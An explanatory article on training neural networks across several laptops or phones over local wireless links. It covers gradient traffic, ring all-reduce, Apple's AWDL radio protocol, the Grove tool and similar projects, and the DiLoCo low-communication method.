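# Training neural networks on laptops and phones over local wireless links, without a cloud

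## What devices must exchange to train one model

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means changing those numbers, a little at a time, until the network makes few errors on example data. Companies train the largest networks in data centres, where fast cables join thousands of specialised chips. Several laptops or phones in one room can train a network together if they use a direct radio link or a local network to share what each has computed.

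Training over local wireless links is difficult because an ordinary training step produces far more data than a radio link can carry in the time the step takes. Much of the research therefore tries to send less data, or to send it less often. This kind of training also matters for regulation, because several laws and proposals govern AI by counting chips or computing power, which is harder to do for a group of laptops than for a data centre.

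### One training step

The running example here is a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows a model of nearly this size from raw text to network traffic. The model has 12 layers, reads text in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. A token is a piece of a word, about four characters of English on average.

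A step begins with the forward pass. The device feeds a batch of sequences into the first layer, which computes new values, called activations, for every token and passes them to the second layer, and so on. The device uses the last layer's output to calculate, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It then compares these probabilities with the actual next token in the text and summarizes the mismatch across all positions in one number, the error.

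The device then runs the backward pass, working from the last layer to the first to calculate how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. The optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters, uses the gradient to change them. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how much to change it.

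A device can add up the gradients from several small batches and update the parameters once at the end, which helps when a large batch does not fit in memory. GPT-2 training typically uses about half a million tokens per update. In one example, Avesani and colleagues reach 524,288 tokens by running 16 smaller batches through a single data-centre chip.

The amount of arithmetic follows from these steps. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers). The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the device has to work out the effect of the activations as well as that of the parameters. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training*, give this two-to-one ratio for phones, laptops and data-centre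 chips alike. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, hence the usual estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate omits some of the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which is small when sequences are short. For 124 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, C is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Avesani and colleagues estimate that their Nvidia L40S chip would process that many tokens in about eight hours. A laptop sustaining 5 trillion FLOP per second would need a little over five days, which is why several laptops would be useful.

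### Ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every device holds the whole model and trains on different data. The devices start with identical parameters, and each computes a gradient from its own batch. They then average the gradients and apply the same update, which keeps their copies identical. The devices send gradients over the link. At a given precision, a gradient's size depends only on the number of parameters. With 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, the example model's gradient is 496 MB. Rounding to 16 bits would halve that.

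The averaging step is an all-reduce, an exchange after which every device holds the sum or average of all devices' numbers. The obvious way to do it is for everyone to send everything to everyone else, and with four laptops each would then send 1,488 MB. A ring does better. Each laptop cuts its gradient into four pieces of 124 MB and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum on. After three rounds each laptop holds one finished piece. Three more rounds carry the finished pieces around to everybody. Each laptop has then sent six pieces, or 744 MB. In general, for p devices and a gradient of size M, the amount that each device sends is

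2(p − 1)/p × M

which never exceeds 2M, however many devices join. The total for the group, 2(p − 1)M, does keep growing.

In an older arrangement, one machine, called the parameter server, collects the gradients, updates the parameters and sends them back out. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* that the server's connection limits the whole system. All-reduce avoids that bottleneck, but every device must wait for the slowest one, so a single device on a poor link can slow training by orders of magnitude.

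Federated learning also combines updates from many devices, usually through a central server, but it is meant for participants who hold private data that they cannot share. Each participant trains on its own data and sends out only updates. Diskin and colleagues note that federated methods put privacy ahead of efficiency and often leave most of the available computing power idle. Someone training on a few laptops in a room can copy the data to any of them and does not need a server.

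Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead of the data. Each device holds some of the layers, computes its part of the forward pass and sends the activations to the next device. In the backward pass, the devices send back gradients of the same size. The traffic therefore depends on how much text the devices process, and hardly at all on the number of parameters in the layers. In the example model, one sequence produces about 1.6 MB of 16-bit activations at a boundary between devices, so Avesani and colleagues' batch of 32 sequences requires 50 MB in each direction.

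Splitting the layers this way reduces traffic when batches are small. Six sequences send about 19 MB across a boundary, counting both directions, compared with 496 MB for the gradient. The advantage disappears at around 160 sequences, and a full batch of 524,288 tokens would send 1.6 GB. The second device also cannot start on a sequence until the first has finished its layers and sent the result. Splitting the batch into smaller portions keeps more of the devices busy but does not reduce the total traffic. Devices that hold complete copies of the model can postpone an exchange and train alone for a while, whereas a pipeline has to send activations for every batch.

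Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the devices, so they all work on it at once. They must combine their results within each layer, typically with two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a 12-layer model needs 48 per batch. In Avesani and colleagues' example with eight data-centre chips, an all-reduce is needed every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Even a tiny message between two laptops over Wi-Fi can take longer than that to arrive, so ordinary tensor parallelism is a poor fit for radio links.

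### Memory, and training only an adapter

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. To run a model, a device needs the parameters, which take up 248 MB for the example model at 16 bits, and it can discard most activations once later layers have used them. Training has to keep most activations for the backward pass, as *MONET* (2026) explains, and also store the gradient and the optimiser's running averages. *MegaTrain* (2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter before activations: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's two averages. Using 32-bit numbers throughout raises this to 16 bytes, or about 2 GB for the example model. Including activations, Avesani and colleagues put the memory for training at 4 to 10 times the size of the model.

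Small devices often lack the memory for these multiples. Xue and colleagues report that a phone app can typically use at most about 512 MB, whatever the phone's advertised memory, and that a laptop often has 10 GB or less to spare for training. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 625 million parameters fills 10 GB before any activations are stored. Recomputing activations in the backward pass saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Xue and colleagues conclude that phones training a large model have to split individual layers, because by their estimate a model of 13 billion parameters still needs 3 GB per device when about 4,000 devices combine data and pipeline parallelism. Their own design, Cleave, avoids the usual traffic of tensor parallelism and may well suit phones, but it depends on a central server to hand out pieces of each matrix multiplication and collect the results.

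A demonstration that devices can run a model together is weak evidence that they can train it. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a developer talk of June 2026, shows four desktop Macs running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters that occupies about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. Training all of those parameters would take at least 12 terabytes by the formula in *MegaTrain*. The traffic also differs, because running a model produces no gradients to send. When two devices run the example model as a pipeline, the first sends the second 768 numbers, about 1.5 kilobytes, for each new token.

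A device can train with fewer resources by starting from a finished model, keeping its parameters fixed, and training only a small set of new parameters called an adapter. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of 768 × 768 numbers, 589,824 in all. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 768 × 8 numbers and A has 8 × 768. Only B and A change during training, and together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent as many as W.

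If four matrices in each of the 12 layers get such an addition, the adapter has about 590,000 parameters. Its 32-bit gradient is 2.4 MB, roughly 200 times smaller than the full one. The memory for gradients and optimiser averages shrinks in the same proportion, since both depend on the number of trainable parameters (*A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization*, 2026). The device still needs a good deal of memory for activations, which depend on model size, batch size and sequence length.

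So a slow link need not be much of an obstacle to adjusting an existing model. Apple uses this kind of training in its talk when it spreads fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, over several Macs. But someone must first have trained the original model, and training one from scratch ordinarily means exchanging updates to all of its parameters.

### How much a local link carries

Manufacturers quote the maximum rate at which a radio or port can transmit. Applications get a lower rate because packets carry addressing and error checks, radios wait for one another, and other devices interfere. Apple lists a maximum Wi-Fi rate of 2,400 Mbit/s for its current iPhones and MacBooks, and 1,200 Mbit/s for many older ones.

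Direct Wi-Fi joins two devices without a router. Apple's version is Apple Wireless Direct Link (AWDL), the protocol behind AirDrop. *One Billion Apples' Secret Sauce* (Stute, Kreitschmann and Hollick, 2018) reported that AWDL ran on about 1.2 billion devices. Android phones offer Wi-Fi Direct, and the iPhone and iPad now also support Wi-Fi Aware, a standard that works across manufacturers.

Measured speeds vary widely. Lagos Jenschke, Dias de Amorim and Fdida (2023), in *Nearby connections strategies*, placed five Android phones no more than 20 cm apart and sent 400 MB files between them. The best pairs reached almost 600 Mbit/s. When one phone stayed connected to the four others in a star, as a training group might want, the better links mostly ran at 30 to 40 Mbit/s and many fell below 10. The estimated transfer time for one file was about 8 seconds in pairs and 74.5 seconds in the star.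 Edwards, Goodridge and colleagues (2026), in *Design and empirical validation of a stock-Android software architecture for Wi-Fi Direct*, used cheaper phones and their own relay software and measured peaks of only 16 to 20 Mbit/s.

Using a router does not guarantee faster transfers. The chip maker NXP's *Mobile AP throughput* lists 50 to 55 Mbit/s on a narrow channel and 84 to 107 Mbit/s on a wider one for a MacBook Air connected to a small access point in the 2.4 GHz band. A good home router on a higher band should be faster, but when both computers use Wi-Fi, the data has to cross the air twice. Crowding also affects speed. *App-Based Performance Characterization of Cellular and Wi-Fi Networks in Dense Stadium Deployments* (2026) reports a median download rate between 53 and 61 Mbit/s, after correcting for the measuring app's own interference.

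Bluetooth is far slower. Nordic Semiconductor, a Bluetooth chip maker, measured at most 1.38 Mbit/s between applications, without interference and with the devices scheduled to make contact every 7.5 to 400 milliseconds.

*Light commodity devices for building vehicular ad hoc networks* (2025) reports an average delay of 2.2 milliseconds between two laptops with old Wi-Fi radios, and the table uses that figure for direct Wi-Fi. The table's delays for routers and cables are typical values, and its usable rate for Ethernet is what remains after packet overhead.

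| Link | Nominal rate (Mbit/s) | Usable rate (Mbit/s) | Delay | Time to send 496 MB | Extra equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth Low Energy | 2 | up to 1.4 | 7.5–400 ms between contacts | 48 minutes or more | none |
| Direct Wi-Fi | up to 2,400 | from under 10 to almost 600 | about 2 ms | 7 seconds to more than 6 minutes | none |
| Wi-Fi through a router | up to 2,400 | 50–107 | a few ms | 37–79 seconds | router |
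| Gigabit Ethernet | 1,000 | about 940 | under 1 ms | about 4 seconds | cable; a switch for three or more computers |
| Thunderbolt 5 | 80,000 | below nominal, depending on software | well under 1 ms | 0.05 seconds at the nominal rate | cables |

None of these links needs internet access. A router passes data between the devices in a room even when it has no internet connection.

The time needed to exchange gradients depends almost entirely on the usable data rate. Delay hardly matters. In a ring exchange with six rounds, a delay of 2 milliseconds per round adds 12 milliseconds to a transfer that lasts many seconds.

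### Twenty seconds of sending for one second of computing

At an assumed usable rate of 200 Mbit/s, sending the example gradient of 496 MB (3,968 megabits) once takes about 20 seconds. This rate is middling: it is half of what Lagos Jenschke and colleagues estimated their paired phones achieved, and several times what the star achieved. If a device computes for one second per step at 5 trillion FLOP per second, it can process about six sequences of 1,024 tokens in each step.

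If two laptops each take one second to compute a batch and then 20 seconds to exchange gradients, they need 21 seconds to process two batches, which one laptop alone could process in two seconds. According to EXO Labs, a company that makes software for joining consumer devices into clusters, training in parallel on two machines is faster only if synchronisation takes less time than computing one batch. With n machines, synchronisation must take less than n − 1 times as long as computing one batch. In this example, it would take more than 21 laptops to train faster than one, even if the exchange still took only 20 seconds with so many.

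Larger batches improve the ratio, because computing time grows with the batch while the gradient stays the same size. Diskin and colleagues relied on very large batches for this reason to train models with volunteers over home internet connections. They also warn that departing from the recommended batch size can change the model's quality, which limits how large the batch can be. At the usual 524,288 tokens per update, one laptop computes for about 78 seconds. Four laptops would compute for about 20 seconds each and then spend 30 seconds on a ring all-reduce, making them 1.6 times as fast as one. Adding more laptops shortens only the computing, and the speed-up never reaches two.

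Diskin and colleagues also let the devices compute the next gradient while still exchanging the last one, but this applies each update one step late. In the example, three laptops could then finish an update in about 27 seconds, nearly three times as fast as one, while adding a fourth would make each update slightly slower. This assumes that every laptop can send at the full 200 Mbit/s at the same time. If the three share one radio channel and have to take turns, the exchange alone takes 79 seconds, as long as one laptop needs to do all the computing.

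## Grove: MacBooks training over the AirDrop radio link

In 2026 the developer Swarnim Jain released Grove, an open-source tool that trains one model on several nearby Macs. The Macs find each other over AWDL, AirDrop's radio protocol, so they can train without a router or internet connection.

### How a training run works

One Mac is the coordinator. The others discover it over AWDL and join as workers. If all the Macs share an ordinary Wi-Fi network, Grove switches the connection to that network. The coordinator sends the training script to the workers, so the user doesn't have to copy it to each one. Each Mac then trains its own copy of the model, and the Macs exchange and combine updates during training.

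The workers also need text to train on. Three billion tokens, stored as two-byte numbers, take up 6 GB, and copying them to one worker takes four minutes at 200 Mbit/s, the usable rate in the running example. This is about the size of twelve gradients of the example model with 124 million parameters, but each worker has to receive the text only once.

Grove offers three synchronisation methods, all of which avoid sending the full gradient after every step. With DiLoCo, each Mac trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. DeMo compresses the updates instead, and SparseLoCo combines compression with long stretches of training alone.

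Jain's README, the introductory page of the code repository, gives no measured speeds or training results. Sharma's *Grove*, a short post on the AI community site PromptZone, gives no performance figures either and mentions doubts about whether the link can carry the traffic. Anyone with two Macs can try the code, but Jain has not shown that two Macs running Grove finish a training run sooner than one. For now, the best guide to Grove's likely speed is other people's measurements of AWDL.

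### Using AWDL without AirDrop

Descriptions of Grove as training "over AirDrop" are a little loose, because Grove needs only AWDL, the radio link that AirDrop's file-sharing service runs on. Stute's 2020 dissertation, *Availability by Design*, describes how AirDrop sends a file. The sending device broadcasts shortened hashes of its owner's contact details over Bluetooth, and a nearby device that recognises them switches on AWDL. The two devices set up an encrypted connection, and the file is sent if the receiver's owner accepts it. Requiring someone to accept every update would be impractical for a training tool.

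Apple does not make that link available to every program by default. macOS keeps AWDL inactive until someone uses AirDrop or a program advertises a service that asks for direct connections. Even then, a filter blocks ordinary programs from accepting connections over AWDL, which prevents a stranger at an airport from browsing a Mac's shared files. According to *Demo* (Stute, Kreitschmann and Hollick, 2018), a Mac program can get past the filter by setting a special option on its network connections or by using NetService, an Apple programming interface that handles discovery and opens the connection. Grove handles this part with a helper written in Swift, Apple's programming language.

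Yggdrasil (2019), a program that links computers into a mesh network, used both tricks. It advertised a dummy service to activate AWDL, then set the special option so that two Macs could connect. The Macs stayed connected when the developers moved them to different Wi-Fi networks. The developers could not get this to work on iPhones, where Yggdrasil runs as a VPN extension and Apple does not let such extensions use the AWDL interface.

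Stute and colleagues found that AWDL neither encrypts traffic nor checks who sent it, so applications have to provide their own security. AirDrop, for example, adds encryption. Unless a tool that sends out scripts for other machines to run also adds protection, someone within radio range could read the scripts or the updates, and might be able to replace them.

AWDL is also proprietary and undocumented, so Apple could change it in ways that break Grove. The European Commission has ordered Apple to support Wi-Fi Aware, a cross-manufacturer standard, and heise online's *Peer-to-peer WLAN by order of the EU* predicts that this standard will replace AWDL in practice in the longer term. That might eventually let a MacBook train with an Android phone over a direct link. But Apple's sample code for Wi-Fi Aware, *Building peer-to-peer apps*, lists iOS 26 as its platform and does not mention macOS.

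### How AWDL divides up time

The Wi-Fi chip in a laptop or phone can usually tune to only one channel at a time. If one Mac is tuned to its router on channel 36 and another is on channel 44, they cannot receive each other's signals. AWDL solves this with a timetable, which Stute and colleagues reconstructed by analysing Apple's Wi-Fi driver and recording the radio traffic.

The timetable is divided into windows of about 16 milliseconds. Apple always groups four windows into a slot of about 66 milliseconds, and sixteen slots make a cycle of just over one second. Each device regularly broadcasts a list of the channels it will use in the sixteen slots. To send data, a Mac compares the receiver's list with its own and waits for a slot when both will be on the same channel. The shared channel is usually channel 6 in the 2.4 GHz band or, in the 5 GHz band, channel 44 or 149 depending on the country.

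This requires the devices' clocks to roughly match, so the devices elect a master to provide the time. Apple's patent mentions battery level and signal strength as possible criteria. In practice, each device draws a random number, and the device with the highest number becomes master. Newer versions of AWDL draw from a higher range. If the master leaves, the other devices detect this after about 1.5 seconds and another takes over, without interrupting transfers between those that remain.

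Any two Macs in range can talk directly, so the master doesn't relay data for the others. The master can be a different Mac from Grove's coordinator. In Wi-Fi Direct, the equivalent used by Android phones, one device relays traffic between the rest, much like a router, and the group has to form again if that device leaves.

As far as Stute and colleagues can tell, Apple chose long slots to reduce the share of time lost to channel changes and clock errors. Changing channel takes at least 8 milliseconds, and AWDL tolerates clock errors of about 3 milliseconds, so each slot needs a 3-millisecond margin at each end. That leaves 2 milliseconds of a 16-millisecond window for data, or 12.5 percent, compared with about 78 percent of a full slot. Staying on one channel for several slots in a row avoids most of the switching delay.

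AWDL's share of the time depends on what else the Mac is doing. When it has no data to send, AWDL takes at least a quarter of the slots. During a transfer it can take all of them, unless the Mac is also connected to a router, which then keeps at least a quarter. Stute and colleagues recorded one pattern that alternates four slots for AWDL with four for the router. A packet that just misses the AWDL slots may then wait about a quarter of a second, which is negligible beside a 40-second transfer of gradients but could be noticeable if the Macs exchange small updates very often.

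AWDL also limits how far apart the laptops can be, because it ignores neighbours whose signal falls below a fairly high threshold, presumably to avoid unstable connections. Laptops on the same table should be fine, but those at opposite ends of a building may not find each other, even if both have a usable connection to the same router.

### How fast AWDL is

The highest published speed comes from *Availability by Design*. Stute placed a 2012 iMac and a 2015 MacBook Pro in a tent that blocks outside radio signals and ran fifty ten-second transfers in each configuration. AWDL averaged 758 Mbit/s, compared with 773 Mbit/s when the iMac acted as an ordinary Wi-Fi access point for the MacBook. The timetable therefore slows transfers very little when the Macs are doing nothing else.

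Stute then had the MacBook exchange data with the iMac over AWDL and with a separate access point at the same time. With everything on channel 44, the two connections carried a total of 529 Mbit/s. When Stute moved the access point to channel 36, the MacBook had to switch back and forth between channels, and the total dropped about 13 percent to 459 Mbit/s, with 300 over AWDL and 159 to the access point.

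Yggdrasil's developers measured much lower speeds outside a laboratory. Two Macs side by side transferred data at 105 to 147 Mbit/s over ten seconds, averaging about 128. The traffic passed through the mesh-network software, which may have slowed it. The post does not give the Mac models or say how busy the surrounding channels were. It is hard to know which of these differences mattered most. The running example's 200 Mbit/s lies between the results of the two tests, somewhat nearer the lower one. Newer Macs have faster radios, so a pair today may well do better.

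Neither test had three or more Macs sending data over AWDL. Yggdrasil's developers note that they did not have enough Macs to try it.

AWDL can also slow down ordinary Wi-Fi on the same device. In the talk *Apple Wireless Direct Link*, Visser, a researcher at the Japanese network provider IIJ, traced stuttering in a video-game stream to an iPad and other Apple devices hopping between channels. Switching the router to AWDL's channels raised the steady speed from 50 to 105 Mbit/s and cut the longest ping time from 92.4 to 9.9 milliseconds. The same change would probably help someone running Grove near a router, because the Macs could then reach the router and each other without changing channel.

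### What sharing one channel costs

The speeds above are for one pair of machines. When more Macs join, the whole group shares roughly 200 Mbit/s, because devices on the same radio channel have to take turns.

A ring all-reduce among n devices sends 2(n − 1)S in total, where S is the size of the gradient. If the shared channel carries R bits per second, the exchange takes

time = 2(n − 1)S/R

Each additional device adds another 2S/R to the exchange time. On a wired network with a switch, every device has its own cable and all can send at once, so the exchange never takes longer than 2S/R.

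Sending one copy of the example model's full 32-bit gradient takes 19.84 seconds at 200 Mbit/s. A single synchronisation between two Macs sends the equivalent of two copies, which takes about 40 seconds of airtime. With four Macs, it sends the equivalent of six copies, which takes 119 seconds.

If all the Macs use a Wi-Fi router, the exchange takes twice as long because every packet is transmitted twice, once to the router and once from it. Stute and colleagues note that in the usual arrangement, this happens even when the two computers are within radio range of each other.

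| Number of Macs | Switched network, 200 Mbit/s per cable | Direct radio, 200 Mbit/s shared | Wi-Fi router, 200 Mbit/s shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 s | 40 s | 79 s |
| 3 | 26 s | 79 s | 159 s |
| 4 | 30 s | 119 s | 238 s |
| 8 | 35 s | 278 s | 556 s |

Grove's move to ordinary Wi-Fi is therefore not always an improvement. A router with a wider channel or a better signal may make up for sending the data over the air twice, and the Macs no longer need to hop between channels. Connecting one Mac to the router by cable also helps, because its traffic then crosses the air only once. But two Macs on a table with a good AWDL connection could easily lose speed by switching to a mediocre router.

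Using the coordinator as a parameter server takes as long as using a ring when all the Macs share one radio channel. The coordinator receives n − 1 copies and sends n − 1 copies, so the total traffic is 2(n − 1)S, the same as for the ring. The ring is faster on a wired network because it spreads that traffic over many cables.

Broadcasting would not save time, even though one transmission can reach all the other Macs at once and four Macs would need to send only four copies in total instead of six. *Availability by Design* reports that AWDL sends messages for several receivers in only two of its sixteen slots, so broadcasting would get about an eighth of the airtime, which more than cancels the saving from sending fewer copies. An application also can't easily have one pair of Macs communicate on channel 44 while another pair uses channel 149, because the operating system sets the timetable.

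The formula also assumes that the channel's total data rate stays the same however many devices compete for it. The slow star network of phones tested by Lagos Jenschke and colleagues suggests that real groups may do worse.

### How many laptops are worth adding

More laptops finish the computing sooner but take longer to synchronise. Let C be the time one laptop needs to compute an update alone, and t the time to send one copy of the gradient. With n laptops on a shared channel, each update takes

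T(n) = C/n + 2(n − 1)t

and T is smallest when n is about √(C/2t).

At the usual 524,288 tokens per update, C is 78 seconds for the example laptop. At 200 Mbit/s, t is 19.84 seconds and the best n is 1.4. Two laptops spend 39 seconds computing and 40 seconds exchanging gradients, so they take slightly longer than one laptop alone. An update takes 105 seconds with three laptops and 139 seconds with four.

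The result is better at Stute's 758 Mbit/s, where one copy takes 5.2 seconds. An update then takes about 50 seconds with two laptops, 47 with three and 51 with four. Three laptops are 1.7 times as fast as a single machine.

Ten laptops would be the best number if t were about 0.39 seconds. At 200 Mbit/s, that means cutting the traffic roughly fiftyfold, and ten laptops would then be a little over five times as fast as one. Grove therefore needs methods such as DiLoCo or SparseLoCo and could not rely on a faster Wi-Fi chip alone. The airtime calculation does not show whether the model learns as much from each token when the devices synchronise less often or exchange less detail.

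A ring also breaks if someone closes a laptop in the middle of an exchange. Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues point out in *Moshpit SGD* that running protocols such as ring all-reduce at scale requires a reliable, high-speed network found only in dedicated clusters. AWDL recovers quickly from a missing master, which keeps the radio link going, but the training program still has to handle the missing numbers.

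### Similar tools

Several other projects let people train on the computers they already have. They mostly rely on an existing local network.

AirTrain is the tool most similar to Grove. gentic.news' *AirTrain Enables Distributed ML Training on MacBooks Over Wi-Fi* (2026), an AI-generated article, says that AirTrain trains models across Macs using DiLoCo and synchronises every 500 steps. The Macs find each other over ordinary Wi-Fi with mDNS, a protocol in which devices announce themselves on the local network. AirDrop also uses mDNS, but over AWDL. Macs can join or leave during a run, and one user can pass a partly trained model to another to continue training.

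Some of the article's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the data for a model with 124 million parameters as about 500 MB and the time for each synchronisation as about 2 seconds. Sending 500 MB in 2 seconds requires 2,000 Mbit/s in one direction. Two Macs each sending that much over a shared channel would need 4,000 Mbit/s, more than the 2,400 Mbit/s maximum that Apple lists for its current MacBooks. At 200 Mbit/s, the exchange would take 40 seconds over a direct link and 80 seconds through a router.

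The basic idea still works after the correction. If each step takes one second, the Macs train for more than eight minutes between synchronisations, so a pause of 40 or even 80 seconds is tolerable. The article's claim that a MacBook with 128 GB of memory can train a model with 70 billion parameters is harder to defend, because full training at 12 bytes per parameter would need 840 GB before counting activations. Training only an adapter would need much less memory.

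MacFleet also finds Macs with mDNS and works over Wi-Fi, Ethernet or Thunderbolt. It uses PyTorch or MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. It gives faster Macs a larger share of the data and adjusts when a machine slows down because of heat. Unlike Grove, it runs a ring all-reduce after every step. It also encrypts connections and makes the Macs prove that they belong to the same group, which AWDL does not do by itself.

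The project page advertises compression that "keeps WiFi viable", but version 2.2 still sends the full gradient. Each Mac picks out the largest values and rounds them, then transmits the whole list, including the zeros. For two Macs sharing 200 Mbit/s through a router, a 100 MB gradient would take 16 seconds per step. The developers plan to fix this in version 2.3, with a target of about 500 KB over Wi-Fi. That target seems to leave out the positions of the chosen values, which the receiver needs to put them back in place. One percent of 25 million numbers at two bytes each is already 500 KB, and a simple four-byte position for each would triple that to 1.5 MB, which is still far less than 100 MB.

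SmolCluster trains models across mixed hardware. In *SmolCluster Distributed Deep Learning Library for Heterogeneous Hardware*, Singh lists Mac minis, MacBooks, Raspberry Pis and Windows machines, all exchanging data through ordinary network connections. The user can choose all-reduce, a parameter server or several other arrangements. One setting lets a device use gradients that are up to K steps old instead of waiting for every other device, which is useful when a slow Raspberry Pi trains alongside a faster MacBook. Old gradients were computed on an earlier version of the model, so a large K may harm learning. Singh gives no measurements of this trade-off.

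DaisyChain-Web needs no installation. People open a web page on several devices, and the page groups those on the same network and trains a small language model from random parameters. Devices elsewhere can join with a room code if the room's creator approves them. The browsers exchange updates directly, but the page and most of the training text come from a server on the internet. A device that loses its connection to the text uses a small built-in collection instead.

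The model predicts one character at a time. The page recommends at least four devices for widths above 64; by comparison, the example model has a width of 768. A standard transformer layer of width 64 has about 49,000 parameters, so its 32-bit gradient is 0.2 MB and takes about 8 milliseconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. At that size, synchronising after every step over Wi-Fi is not much of a problem. The developers call the program a proof of concept and warn people to train only with those they trust, because it does not authenticate the gradients it receives.

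| Project | How devices find each other | When they synchronise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove | AWDL, then ordinary Wi-Fi if available | depends on the method | public code, no speeds or training results |
| AirTrain | mDNS on a local network | every 500 steps | second-hand claims from gentic.news |
| MacFleet | mDNS, with a pairing code | every step | public code and sample output from one Mac |
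| SmolCluster | the user configures the machines | every step, or with gradients up to K steps old | a list of features from Singh |
| DaisyChain-Web | same network or room code | every step | a web page that anyone can try |

None of the five has a published test comparing several devices with one on the same training task. Such a test would not be difficult to run. It would measure how long training takes to reach a given error on one, two, three and four Macs, how much data the Macs send, and how long they spend waiting. For Grove, it would also be useful to repeat the runs with AWDL and with a router, since the airtime calculation suggests that the better choice will vary from room to room.

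## DiLoCo: synchronising every few hundred steps

Grove and AirTrain both use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each device trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) designed the method at Google DeepMind for groups of chips in different data centres. Each exchange sends as much data as an ordinary gradient, so exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 500. However, the copies drift apart while they train alone, so the group may learn less from the same text.

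### One round of training

All devices begin a round with the same parameters, θ. Each takes H local steps on its own part of the text, usually with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also pulls the parameters slightly towards zero. If device i finishes with parameters θᵢ, its pseudo-gradient is

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The n devices then average their pseudo-gradients, for example with a ring all-reduce:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

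Subtracting this average from θ would simply give every device the average of all the copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ like a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, the outer optimiser. This uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past averages, so the model moves further in directions on which several rounds agree:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v)

The whole procedure is short:

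```
give every device the same parameters θ, and set v = 0
repeat until the text runs out:
    on every device i, at the same time:
        θᵢ = θ
        repeat H times:
            compute the gradient on the next batch
            update θᵢ with AdamW
        Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
    Δ = average of all Δᵢ        (the only communication)
    v = 0.9v + Δ
    θ = θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v)
```

Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and two laptops move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. The outer update sets it to 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.894, which is slightly further than either laptop moved it.

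Each device keeps its own Adam averages. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them, but this tripled the traffic without improving the model much. DiLoCo also has to store θ and v, which adds about 1 GB of memory for the example model.

The idea is much older than DiLoCo. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging in 2017 for phones that keep their data private. In 2018, Stich analysed much the same method under the name local SGD (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser). Both methods average the copies without an outer optimiser, which federated learning researchers added later.

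DiLoCo's main novelty was a combination that works for language models: AdamW on each device, Nesterov momentum between rounds, and far more local steps than the 20 or fewer in most earlier work. Plain averaging and Adam both did worse than Nesterov momentum for the update between rounds. The theory is still incomplete, because a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function.

### The example laptops with H = 500

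In the running example, a laptop takes one second per step, and two laptops sharing 200 Mbit/s need 40 seconds for an exchange. If they synchronise after every step, they spend more than 97 percent of their time communicating. If they synchronise every 500 steps (H = 500), they train for 500 seconds and then communicate for 40, so communication takes 7 percent of the time. With four laptops, an exchange takes 119 seconds, which raises that share to 19 percent.

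| Laptops | Exchange, direct radio | Share of time communicating, H = 1 | Share of time communicating, H = 500 | Text processed, compared with one laptop | Time for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% | 0% | 1.0× | 5.2 days |
| 2 | 40 s | 98% | 7% | 1.9× | 2.8 days |
| 4 | 119 s | 99% | 19% | 3.2× | 1.6 days |
| 8 | 278 s | nearly 100% | 36% | 5.1× | 1 day |

With a Wi-Fi router instead of a direct link, the shares would rise to 14 percent for two laptops and 32 percent for four. In all these cases the group processes text faster than one laptop. Whether it also produces a good model faster depends on how much the copies lose by training apart.

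### How well the copies learn

A gradient from a single batch is noisy because it reflects the particular sentences in that batch. Over hundreds of steps, much of this noise cancels out, leaving movement towards parameters that suit the text in general. If two copies of the model start from the same point and see similar text, their parameters tend to differ in detail but stay compatible enough to average. Douillard and colleagues found some support for this, as the pseudo-gradients of different workers pointed in more similar directions when H was larger.

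The main DiLoCo experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and eight workers, each a machine with 16 data-centre chips. The model first had 24,000 steps of ordinary training, then 128 rounds of 500 local steps. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The times below exclude communication.

| Training method | Text and computation | Time | Perplexity |
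|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight copies | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of text and computation. It did worse than a single copy of the model that took all the steps one after another, although that copy would need eight times as long. The last row matters to someone deciding whether to add laptops, because a single laptop could take those steps in sequence.

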